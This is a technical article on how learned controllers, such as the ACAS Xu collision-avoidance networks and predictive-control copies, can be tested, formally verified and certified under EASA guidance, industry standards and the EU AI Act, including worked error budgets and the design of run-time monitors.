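A network can satisfy every property on such a list and still disagree with its expert. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, from April 2026, compares five of the 45 networks with the tables at every grid point in the relevant part of each table. The networks matched the tables at 92.30% to 98.54% of the points where the advice was "clear of conflict", but at only 57.44% to 69.95% of the points where the tables advised a turn.

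An overall average can hide this weakness. If 10% of states need a turn, a network that agrees with the table on 60% of those states and 98% of the rest still has an overall agreement of about 94%.

Errors in the networks may not explain all of the disagreement. The tables in this comparison have ten values for the time until loss of vertical separation, but the networks have nine, so engineers may have trained them on a different version of the tables. The comparison also counts all grid points equally, although some encounters are far more common than others.

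The same paper tests the properties from the Reluplex study on the tables, and several fail. For example, the rule that an aircraft approaching from the left should trigger "strong right" holds for only three of the five previous pieces of advice. A proof that a network obeys this rule everywhere would therefore also prove that it sometimes departs from the tables. Neither kind of proof can count as evidence of safety until someone decides whether the table or the rule is correct.

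Exact compression of a finite table can remove the need for a network. A binary decision diagram represents the table as a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and stores repeated parts only once. The five diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables and need about 12 megabytes in total instead of 4.7 gigabytes. On a desktop computer, the largest diagram took 0.45 microseconds per decision on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks. But the diagrams store only the final advice, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft are nearby.

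### Safety Nets

Another option is to keep the network and store corrections for its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) study this approach, which Damour and colleagues introduced in 2021, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. The system first looks up each input in a small table of corrections. If the input is there, the system returns the stored advice. Otherwise, it uses the network.

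In the 2021 version, a verifier divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove for each box that the network's advice agreed with the table's. Where it found no proof, the system kept the original table entries. A proof covers every input in its box, but the study was limited to one fixed speed for each aircraft and to encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation.

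Christensen and colleagues use a simpler check. They run the network at every grid point of the table and store the points where it is wrong. The grid points cover every input the system can receive after rounding, so a perfect score proves that the network matches the table on all of them. They train on the whole table and need no held-out data, because they want the network to memorise the table.

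They built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbing or descending. The turning networks were right at 99.65% of grid points on average, which left about 7,500 corrections to store. The climbing and descending networks were right at 97.77%, which left about 800,000. The complete turning system needs 4.8 mebibytes. The other needs 223 mebibytes, nearly all of it for stored corrections. A less accurate network would need a larger table of corrections, but the combined system would be just as correct.

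This guarantee applies only at the grid points. The turning system divides the full circle of directions into 41 values, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, and rounds every reading to the nearest one. The original system interpolates between neighbouring grid points, so the two systems can give different advice for readings that fall between them. A Safety Net also does not protect against sensor errors. If an error moves a reading to the next grid point, the system returns the correct advice for that point rather than for the actual encounter.

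The full versions of these collision-avoidance systems have up to 10,000 times as many states, so checking and storing corrections for them would take far more computing time and memory.

A proof that the advice prevents collisions has to include the motion of both aircraft. Reachability analysis does this by computing, step by step, a set that contains every position the aircraft could reach under the network's advice. If that set never includes a collision, the system is safe for the starting positions and aircraft behaviour covered by the analysis. Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers used this method to prove that networks for the two simplified systems avoid collisions. They also cite a 2023 comparison of verification tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found that no tool could both settle every case and handle large problems.

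### From sampled errors to a limit everywhere

Checking every grid point works for a table, but most controllers receive continuous measurements. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, from October 2026, fills the gaps between samples with Lipschitz constants. Suppose that the copy's error is at most $e_D$ at every training point. Between the state $x$ and a training point $x_i$, the expert's command changes by at most $L_{u^*}\|x-x_i\|$ and the copy's by at most $L_{\hat u}\|x-x_i\|$, so

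$$\|\hat u(x)-u^*(x)\|\le e_D+(L_{u^*}+L_{\hat u})\,\|x-x_i\| .$$

If the engineer wants the error to stay below $\epsilon$ everywhere, every state must have a training point within a distance of

$$\delta=\frac{\epsilon-e_D}{L_{u^*}+L_{\hat u}} .$$

The engineer chooses $\epsilon$ first and designs a predictive controller that can tolerate it. A command error of $\epsilon$ moves the next state by at most $L_{f,u}\,\epsilon$, where $L_{f,u}$ measures how strongly commands affect the machine. If the machine can multiply an existing deviation by at most $L_{f,x}$ per step, the deviation after $n$ steps is at most

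$$\frac{L_{f,x}^{\,n}-1}{L_{f,x}-1}\,L_{f,u}\,\epsilon .$$

The predictive controller plans with limits tightened by this amount, so the machine stays within its real limits even when the copy makes its largest permitted error. The engineer then covers the operating region with training points, records the expert's command at each one, and trains the network while keeping its slope below $L_{\hat u}$. If the trained network meets the limits on slope and training error, the predictive controller's guarantees of safety and stability also apply to it.

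| | Chemical reactor | Drone moving up and down |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 2 |
| Hidden layers of the network | 3 layers of 32 units | 3 layers of 16 units |
| Permitted command error $\epsilon$ | 0.05 (10% of the command range) | 3 newtons (5% of the range) |
| Slope limits for expert and copy | 3.15 and 3.5 | 20 and 25 |
| Largest distance to a training point | 0.0060 | 0.0222 |
| Training points | 6,417,883 | 1,231,052 |
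| Largest error at a training point | 0.0014 | 1.92 newtons |
| Largest error in 100 simulated runs | 0.0009 | 1.35 newtons |

In the reactor example, the network reduced the average time to compute a command from 20.7 to 0.6 milliseconds. Neither copy violated a limit in its 100 runs. The reactor's guaranteed error, about 0.041, is nearly 50 times the largest error in those runs, because the inequality covers the worst case, in which the expert and the copy move apart as steeply as their slopes allow.

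The unused part of the reactor's error allowance, about 0.0086, could cover some sensor error. Because the copy's slope is at most 3.5, it could cover an error of up to about 0.0025 moles per litre in a concentration reading. The permitted range of each concentration is 0.4 moles per litre wide.

In the drone example, the tolerance $\epsilon$ requires tighter limits, which by the last prediction steps leave the controller about 31% less altitude range and 37% less velocity range to plan with. A smaller $\epsilon$ would restore some of this range but require a more accurate copy and more training points.

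The guarantee that the paper's title calls "certified" depends on an estimate of the expert's slope limit. For the reactor, this estimate comes from measurements at 10,000 points, which could miss a steeper place. The reactor copy's slope limit is proved from the product of its layer norms. The theorem also requires a nearby training point on the same smooth piece of the control law, because a predictive controller's command can change abruptly where a different constraint takes effect. Close spacing alone does not guarantee such a point.

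The number of training points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With the same spacing and similar ranges, a reactor with eight variables instead of four would need roughly 40 trillion points, the square of 6.4 million.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

An engineer can prove stability without comparing the copy with an expert, by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity $V$ that falls at every step under the copy's control. For the one-variable machine described earlier, with the command $-0.7x$ and the actuator limited to 1, $V=x^2$ falls from every state with $0<|x|<5$, which proves that the machine converges from anywhere in that range.

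Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, show why a falling quantity is not enough by itself. The machine $x_{t+1}=2x_t$ doubles its distance at every step. Yet the function

$$V(x)=\tfrac15(x^2-4)^2$$

falls at every step that starts within 0.5 of the target. It drops from about 3.1 at $x=0.25$ to about 2.8 at $x=0.5$ and 1.8 at $x=1$, because it is highest at the target and the machine is rolling down the other side. A valid proof must also show that the machine cannot leave the region where $V$ falls. If it can't, and $V$ is continuous, never negative, and falls by at least $\|x\|^2$ at each step, Detailleur and colleagues prove that $V$ must be lowest at the target.

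To check these conditions for a whole region, they describe the network exactly with polynomials. The output $y$ of a ReLU unit with input $z$ is the only number that satisfies

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y(y-z)=0 .$$

The requirement that $V$ falls then becomes a requirement that a certain polynomial is never negative. A computer tries to prove this by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares, as in

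$$x^2-2xy+2y^2=(x-y)^2+y^2 .$$

An optimisation program can search for such a sum and for $V$ at the same time. Detailleur and colleagues' method starts with a small region around the target, proves that the machine stays in it and converges, and then repeatedly enlarges the region.

They tested the method on an unstable machine with two state variables and a limited actuator. They trained a network with two hidden layers of five units on 62,500 commands from a predictive controller, then adjusted its last layer so that the machine could rest exactly at the target. After seven rounds, the method proved convergence from a region somewhat smaller than the one where the predictive controller can operate. The proved region also includes some states outside the predictive controller's range, which a test of copying error could not have covered because there is no command to copy there.

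In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train the controller and the Lyapunov function $V$ together, as two networks with limited slopes. Training penalises every sampled state at which $V$ is not positive or does not fall fast enough under the worst disturbance within a stated limit. Under a lasting disturbance, $V$ has to fall only outside a small ball around the target, so the result is ultimate boundedness, as in the lemma of Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues.

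Because training checks only samples, a separate program must verify the result. It divides the region into boxes and evaluates each condition at the centre of every box. The slope limits also limit how sharply the networks can curve, and the program uses these limits to calculate the worst value the condition could take elsewhere in the box. If that value is acceptable, the box passes. Otherwise the program cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half.

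Wei and colleagues applied the method to six simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum, a system with three state variables, a cart and pole, a two-dimensional drone model and a robot arm. The curvature limits help the program finish with fewer boxes, but the worst-case number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With slope limits alone, halving the numerical tolerance may require 4 times as many boxes for two variables and 64 times as many for six.

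Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding whether a closed loop containing a neural network is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single unit.

### The machine, the arithmetic and the camera

Every closed-loop proof relies on a model of the machine. The proof with $V=x^2$ and the command $-0.7x$ would still hold if the uncontrolled distance grew by 60% per step instead of 20%, since the loop would then multiply the distance by 0.9 each step. With growth of 80%, the factor would be 1.1 and the machine would diverge. Wei and colleagues allow for errors in the model by treating the difference between the model and the real machine as a disturbance, but the engineer has to know a limit on that difference. They state that their method cannot certify a machine whose dynamics are unknown.

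A proof covers only the perturbations included in its assumptions, so a fault outside that set can still cause a failure. For example, a proof that allows for wind does not automatically allow for a false sensor reading, because wind moves the machine, while a false reading changes the controller's command. The engineer has to include both in the assumptions for the proof to cover them.

Rounding can also undermine a proof. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed and corrected the accumulated error when it exceeded a millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers. Detailleur and colleagues used a solver with a tolerance of a millionth, and the function they report contains tiny coefficients that would have to be exactly zero in a true sum of squares. Wei and colleagues' program can accept a condition that fails by less than a chosen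 tolerance. These errors are probably harmless where the proved conditions hold by a wide margin, but a strict proof would need a final check with exact or interval arithmetic, like the one Cyranka and colleagues used for their orbits.

The computer that runs the controller rounds numbers too. When Irfan and colleagues converted their compressed driving network to 8-bit integers, it began to fail at stop signs. A proof about the original weights would not have covered the 8-bit version.

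Controllers that use cameras are the hardest to verify. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, whereas the largest gesture network that Lechner and colleagues tested has 304 million parameters and takes whole images as input. Samples cannot cover the possible inputs, since even a 784-pixel image with only two brightness levels has about $10^{236}$ possible versions. Interval bounds and smoothing can still limit the effect of small pixel changes around a given image. But a closed-loop proof requires a description of the images the camera could deliver in each state of the machine, and no simple formula describes every view of a road from 20 centimetres left of the lane centre. An engineer can instead assume a limit on the error in the position estimated from the image and prove that the rest of the loop tolerates it. The proof then holds only while the camera and its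 network stay within that limit, and engineers usually have to establish by testing that they do.

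## What regulators and standards ask for beyond accuracy

Before a learned controller goes into service on an aircraft, a certifier has to decide whether the tests and proofs are enough. In Europe this is largely the job of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance that covers systems that assist or work with a person and excludes systems that keep learning in service.

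### What EASA asks about a trained network

EASA sets separate objectives for accuracy, generalisation, stability and robustness.

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | Evidence that EASA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The error on test data that played no part in training | Measurement |
| Generalisation | A limit on how much larger the average error can be in operation than in development | A statistical bound, checked on the test data |
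| Stability of training | How far small changes in the training data or initial weights affect the result | Analysis |
| Stability of the trained network | The effect on the output of expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise | Tests of normal, edge and corner cases across the whole operational design domain |
| Robustness | Behaviour in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog | Tests that include inputs from outside the domain and deliberately misleading ones |

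Clean test error covers only the first of these. EASA sets no numerical limits for stability or robustness. The applicant chooses the measures and acceptable levels, but the perturbations in the stability tests should represent the operational design domain. If a position sensor can be wrong by 2 centimetres, testing with errors of 2 millimetres is not enough.

The generalisation objective sounds as if it might cover perturbed inputs, but it concerns average error on data of the same kind. One formula that EASA gives for the gap $G$ between operational and training error is

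$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures the complexity of the family of networks, and the bound fails with probability at most $\delta$. With $d=13{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta=0.01$, the gap could be as large as 0.26 on an error scale from 0 to 1. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests using bounds from test data for now, which do not depend on complexity. A standard bound of this type, Hoeffding's inequality, gives about 0.015 for 10,000 independent test points. Neither bound limits sensitivity. The lopsided two-sensor controller described earlier has no generalisation gap at all as long as its sensors agree.

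For accuracy, EASA asks that tests cover every pair of domain parameters. If a system has 14 parameters and an engineer divides each into five ranges, there are 91 pairs of parameters and 2,275 combinations of ranges to test. These tests can miss a fault that appears only when three parameters take unusual values together, but testing every combination of all 14 would take about 6.1 billion cases. For stability, EASA asks for coverage of the whole domain, which is harder to achieve. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one suggested approach, which divides the domain into small boxes and checks each one, and notes that this becomes very difficult as the number of parameters grows.

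Christensen and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests can't establish whether a controller is robust. EASA considers formal methods promising for the robustness objective but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs about inputs close to particular ones.

The applicant has to repeat the stability and robustness checks on the version of the network that runs on the aircraft's computer, and to assess the effect of pruning and quantisation. An engineer who followed this guidance would have tested the 8-bit driving network described earlier instead of relying on the results for the original network.

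The stability objectives concern the network's output. EASA leaves the behaviour of the complete system to established aircraft certification methods, so an applicant who meets the objectives must still show separately how a change in the command affects the aircraft.

### A regression model on a helicopter

Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight in flight, so operators use a cautious estimate. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA that estimates the weight during take-off. The network reads 14 flight parameters 25 times, at half-second intervals. It doesn't control anything, but its output is a continuous number, and the study turns EASA's objectives into requirements that an engineer can test.

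The first requirement limits the average error to 3% of the maximum take-off weight. On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9%, or about 95 kilograms for a five-tonne helicopter. Valot and colleagues then used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the measured errors, to show with 99% confidence that the average error in operation would be below 2%. That bound assumes that future flights resemble those in the test set.

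Their stability requirement limits the change in the estimate to less than a thousandth of its range when every input changes by the smallest step the computer can represent. This limits the effect of rounding but still allows considerable sensitivity to sensor errors. With 16-bit numbers, the smallest step is 1/65,536 of the input range, so a network with a slope of 65 would pass. If that slope held over a wider range, an error of 1% in every reading would move the weight estimate by 65% of its range.

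The requirement applies to every possible input, but Valot and colleagues checked it on samples and again used bootstrapping to get the 99% confidence limit. Bootstrapping reuses the measured values, so it cannot reveal an input worse than the worst one in the sample.

By contrast, they proved that their network meets the robustness requirement for every permitted input. They replaced parts of the network with functions whose outputs cannot exceed fixed limits, then used interval arithmetic to show that no internal value overflows. This proof is useful because an overflow could make the estimate meaningless, but a network that misjudged the weight on every rainy day could also meet the requirement.

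They also required the network on the helicopter's computer to give exactly the same output as the trained one. Eight of nine combinations of processor, software and number format did so on the test data. The ninth rounded differently because its processor combined multiplication and addition into one operation.

### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules, and published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2 of the concept paper, so the objectives above will probably shape the final rules.

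Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that under the proposal, developers would have to verify robustness as well as performance, and operators would have to watch for deviations in service. At first, EASA would also limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and it would not allow learning in operation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet answered them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

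In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent or only remotely present. Issue 2 can cover a learned controller that copies an expert's commands under a pilot's supervision, but not one that learned by trial and error or flies unsupervised.

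According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the introduction to Proposed Issue 03, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. It aims to keep the uncertainty within known limits, with the declared domain as the main boundary. A system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but never where its failure would be catastrophic.

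Aircraft makers also need an industry standard that sets out how to meet such objectives. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been developing one together since 2019, as ARP6983 and ED-324. By August 2025, a first ballot had brought in about 1,800 comments, and the two bodies planned to publish the standard in June 2026, according to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard missed that date and was still a draft on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

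The first edition will cover only systems that are trained by supervised learning and do not keep learning in service, and only functions up to assurance level C. Level A is for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, so a network with sole control of an airliner's elevators would fall outside the standard. A separate analysis of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) calls for new standards and certification processes designed for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned system during operation and can hand control to a simpler backup. The project behind the report ended in September 2024, before EASA proposed its rules and before much of the recent research on proofs for closed loops.

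### ISO/IEC 24029 and the kinds of evidence

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Its first part, a 2021 overview, groups assessment methods by the kind of evidence they produce. Statistical methods measure the network on samples and give a result with a stated level of confidence. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a stated domain. Empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement.

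The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. It defines stability as the extent to which the network's output stays the same when its inputs vary over a given domain. For a regression-based controller, this has to mean that the output stays within a tolerance.

Statistical tests and formal proofs can give different levels of assurance about the same requirement. Suppose 3,000 random sensor errors all leave the command within its tolerance. We can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of errors drawn the same way would push the command outside it. If the controller reads the sensor 50 times a second and the errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% would still mean one out-of-tolerance command every 20 seconds on average. A formal proof over the same set of errors would show that none of them could cause such a command.

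### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working lives. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. The cybersecurity requirements include protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

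These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems and a year later to AI in products that already need safety approval. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Other new rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026 (THEMIS 5.0, *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again*, 2026).

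Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws. Instead, the Act requires future rules under those laws to take its requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response for aviation.

The article gives no figure for robustness and no method of measuring it, because technical standards are supposed to supply both. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), named the draft European standard prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness.

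### Robustness of what, and to what

A claim of robustness has to specify both a set of perturbations and the property that must hold under them. The documents above use the same two words for quite different claims.

| Source and term | What has to stay within limits | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, stability | The network's output | Sensor noise and other expected input fluctuations |
| EASA, robustness | The network's behaviour | Weather, unusual inputs and adversarial inputs |
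| Valot and colleagues, stability | The weight estimate | Rounding |
| Valot and colleagues, robustness | The network's internal values | All permitted inputs |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, stability | The network's output | Inputs over a stated domain |
| AI Act, robustness | The system's performance | Errors, faults and inconsistencies of unstated size |

Because of these differences, a controller can pass one requirement and fail another. A steering network could meet the rounding requirement but fail under ordinary sensor noise. It could also exceed a limit on its steering command while the vehicle stays within a limit on its position.

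A legislator has a reason to leave the details open, since no single limit could suit a medical device, a crane and a recruitment program. But someone has to specify them for a test to be meaningful. A developer who decides alone can choose a perturbation set small enough to pass. EASA's condition that perturbations represent the operational design domain reduces this freedom, because a certifier can compare the chosen set with the sensor's specifications.

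### A certification budget

The machine from the earlier examples shows how the pieces of evidence combine. Its distance from the target follows $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$, the expert's command is $u_t=-0.7x_t$, and a network copies the expert. The declared operational domain covers every distance up to 1.

The perturbation set comes from the sensor's specifications. Suppose the sensor can have a calibration offset of 0.008, a temperature drift of 0.005 and noise of 0.004, and the machine can move 0.003 before the reading reaches the controller. If all four errors act in the same direction, the reading is wrong by 0.02. The proof therefore has to cover readings up to 1.02.

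The output tolerance comes from the machine's task. Suppose that it has to settle within 0.12 of its target. The final distance is at most twice the largest command error, so the commands may be wrong by 0.06 in total. The engineer reserves 0.01 for the network's copying error on correct readings and leaves 0.05 for the effect of sensor errors. The largest permissible gain, meaning the largest change in the command divided by the largest sensor error, is then

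$$\frac{0.05}{0.02}=2.5 .$$

| Evidence about the network | Largest change in the command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certified gain of at most 2 | At most 0.04 | Requirement proved |
| Certified gain of at most 4 | At most 0.08 | Requirement unproved |
| A search finds a change of 0.03 and none larger | At least 0.03 | Requirement unproved |
| A search finds a change of 0.06 | At least 0.06 | Requirement violated |

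A controller with a certified upper bound of 4 on its gain may still be safe, since its true gain may be 1. The engineer could divide the domain into smaller regions and compute a tighter bound for each, or retrain the network with a limit on its slope. A sensor with a maximum error of 0.0125 would also be enough, because $4\times0.0125=0.05$.

With a certified gain of 2, the closed-loop consequence follows from

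$$|x_{t+1}|\le0.5\,|x_t|+0.01+2\times0.02=0.5\,|x_t|+0.05 .$$

A machine that starts within the domain stays there, and its final distance is at most 0.10. The 0.01 limit on the copying error has to be proved for the whole domain, not taken from a test result.

The result also depends on how the sensor errors are combined. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 0.011 instead of 0.02. With that figure, the certified bound of 4 would limit the change to 0.043, and the controller would pass. This may be a reasonable estimate for a typical sensor, but a particular sensor's offset and drift can both stay near their limits for months.

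If the noise allowance of 0.004 is three standard deviations of bell-curve noise, the noise exceeds it in about 0.27% of readings, or about once every seven seconds at 50 independent readings a second. A few brief excesses may be harmless, but the proof does not cover them unless the engineer increases the allowance.

### Monitoring the assumptions

The proof holds only while the machine stays in its declared domain and the sensor stays within its specifications, so something has to check both during operation. EASA asks applicants to set requirements for monitoring the domain and detecting unusual inputs. The helicopter estimator, for example, has rules that mark its output invalid when the flight parameters are outside the permitted region.

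Checking each input's range separately isn't enough. Readings of 0.30 and 0.31 are both ordinary for the lopsided controller, but the difference between them changes its command by 0.1, so its monitor has to compare the two sensors. Valot and colleagues plan to build a learned detector for unusual combinations of inputs, but it uses unsupervised learning, which ED-324 does not currently cover.

Comparing two sensors does not catch every fault either. If a working sensor can be wrong by up to 0.02, a difference of more than 0.04 means that at least one is faulty. But if one sensor is wrong by 0.06 and the other by 0.02 in the same direction, their readings differ by only 0.04, and the fault goes undetected. A controller that reads the faulty sensor would need a gain of at most $0.05/0.06\approx0.83$ to stay within its tolerance.

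After a monitor finds a fault, the backup controller has to take over while it can still recover the machine. With the actuator limit of 1 described earlier, no controller can bring the machine back from a distance of 5 or more. A faulty network that pushes outward at full force increases the distance from $x$ to $1.2x+1$ in one step. A monitor that needs one step to switch therefore has to act before the distance reaches 3.33. This threshold falls to 1.94 with a delay of two steps and to 0.79 with a delay of three. A slow monitor has to intervene so early that it will sometimes interrupt a network that is working properly.

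### Objections to asking for certified bounds

One objection is that proved bounds are too pessimistic to be useful. In the chemical reactor described earlier, the proved bound on the error was nearly 50 times the largest error in simulation. A certifier who insisted on proofs might reject a good controller, and people could die as a result if that controller was safer than the one it would have replaced.

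Loose bounds are a real difficulty, but they can never make an unsafe controller pass a correctly stated requirement. An engineer can also use the proof where it succeeds and another method where it fails, much as Safety Nets store advice for the inputs on which a network is wrong. If the proof succeeds on 95% of the domain, the engineer can focus testing on the other 5% or exclude it from the declared domain. The certifier then knows which part of the safety case depends on tests.

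Another objection is that perturbation sets such as boxes and balls do not look much like real faults. A box around a series of readings lets each reading be wrong independently of the others. Suppose a controller calculates speed from two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, each with an error of up to 0.02 metres. The box allows the first reading to be 0.02 metres too low and the second 0.02 metres too high, which makes the speed wrong by 0.4 metres per second. The same offset in both readings would cancel out and cause no error in the speed. The box is therefore far too cautious for a sensor whose only error is a constant offset.

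The same box is too small for a frozen sensor. The reading stays the same while the machine moves, so the error can grow well beyond 0.02.

The remedy is to describe each fault by how it changes the input. A constant offset is one unknown number no matter how many readings the network receives, so a proof has to cover one unknown instead of hundreds, which is much easier. A monitor can often detect a frozen sensor because the sensor's readings stop changing. No complete description exists of the images fog can produce, so the evidence has to come from tests at measured levels of visibility, and the operational domain has to specify a minimum visibility. A proof that covers small pixel changes cannot replace those tests.

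Some engineers may argue that a certifier does not need to know the network's sensitivity if the whole system has enough redundancy. Aircraft already rely on duplicated parts, and Article 15 mentions redundancy as a way to achieve robustness. For example, a controller with three sensors can use the middle reading, which is within 0.02 of the truth if two of the readings are, however wrong the third is.

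This removes the large error of a single faulty sensor, but the controller must still tolerate the remaining 0.02, so the limit of 2.5 on its gain still applies. Redundancy also works much less well when one cause affects every copy. Fog can cause the same error in all three cameras, and three identical networks that receive the same reading will give the same wrong command. A backup controller of a different design avoids this if it does not depend on the same faulty input and the monitor switches to it in time. If the backup can recover the machine from every state the network could reach before the switch, whatever the network commands, the safety case needs a proof about the backup and the monitor instead of a bound on the network's sensitivity. That proof may be much easier because an engineer can keep both the backup and the monitor simple.
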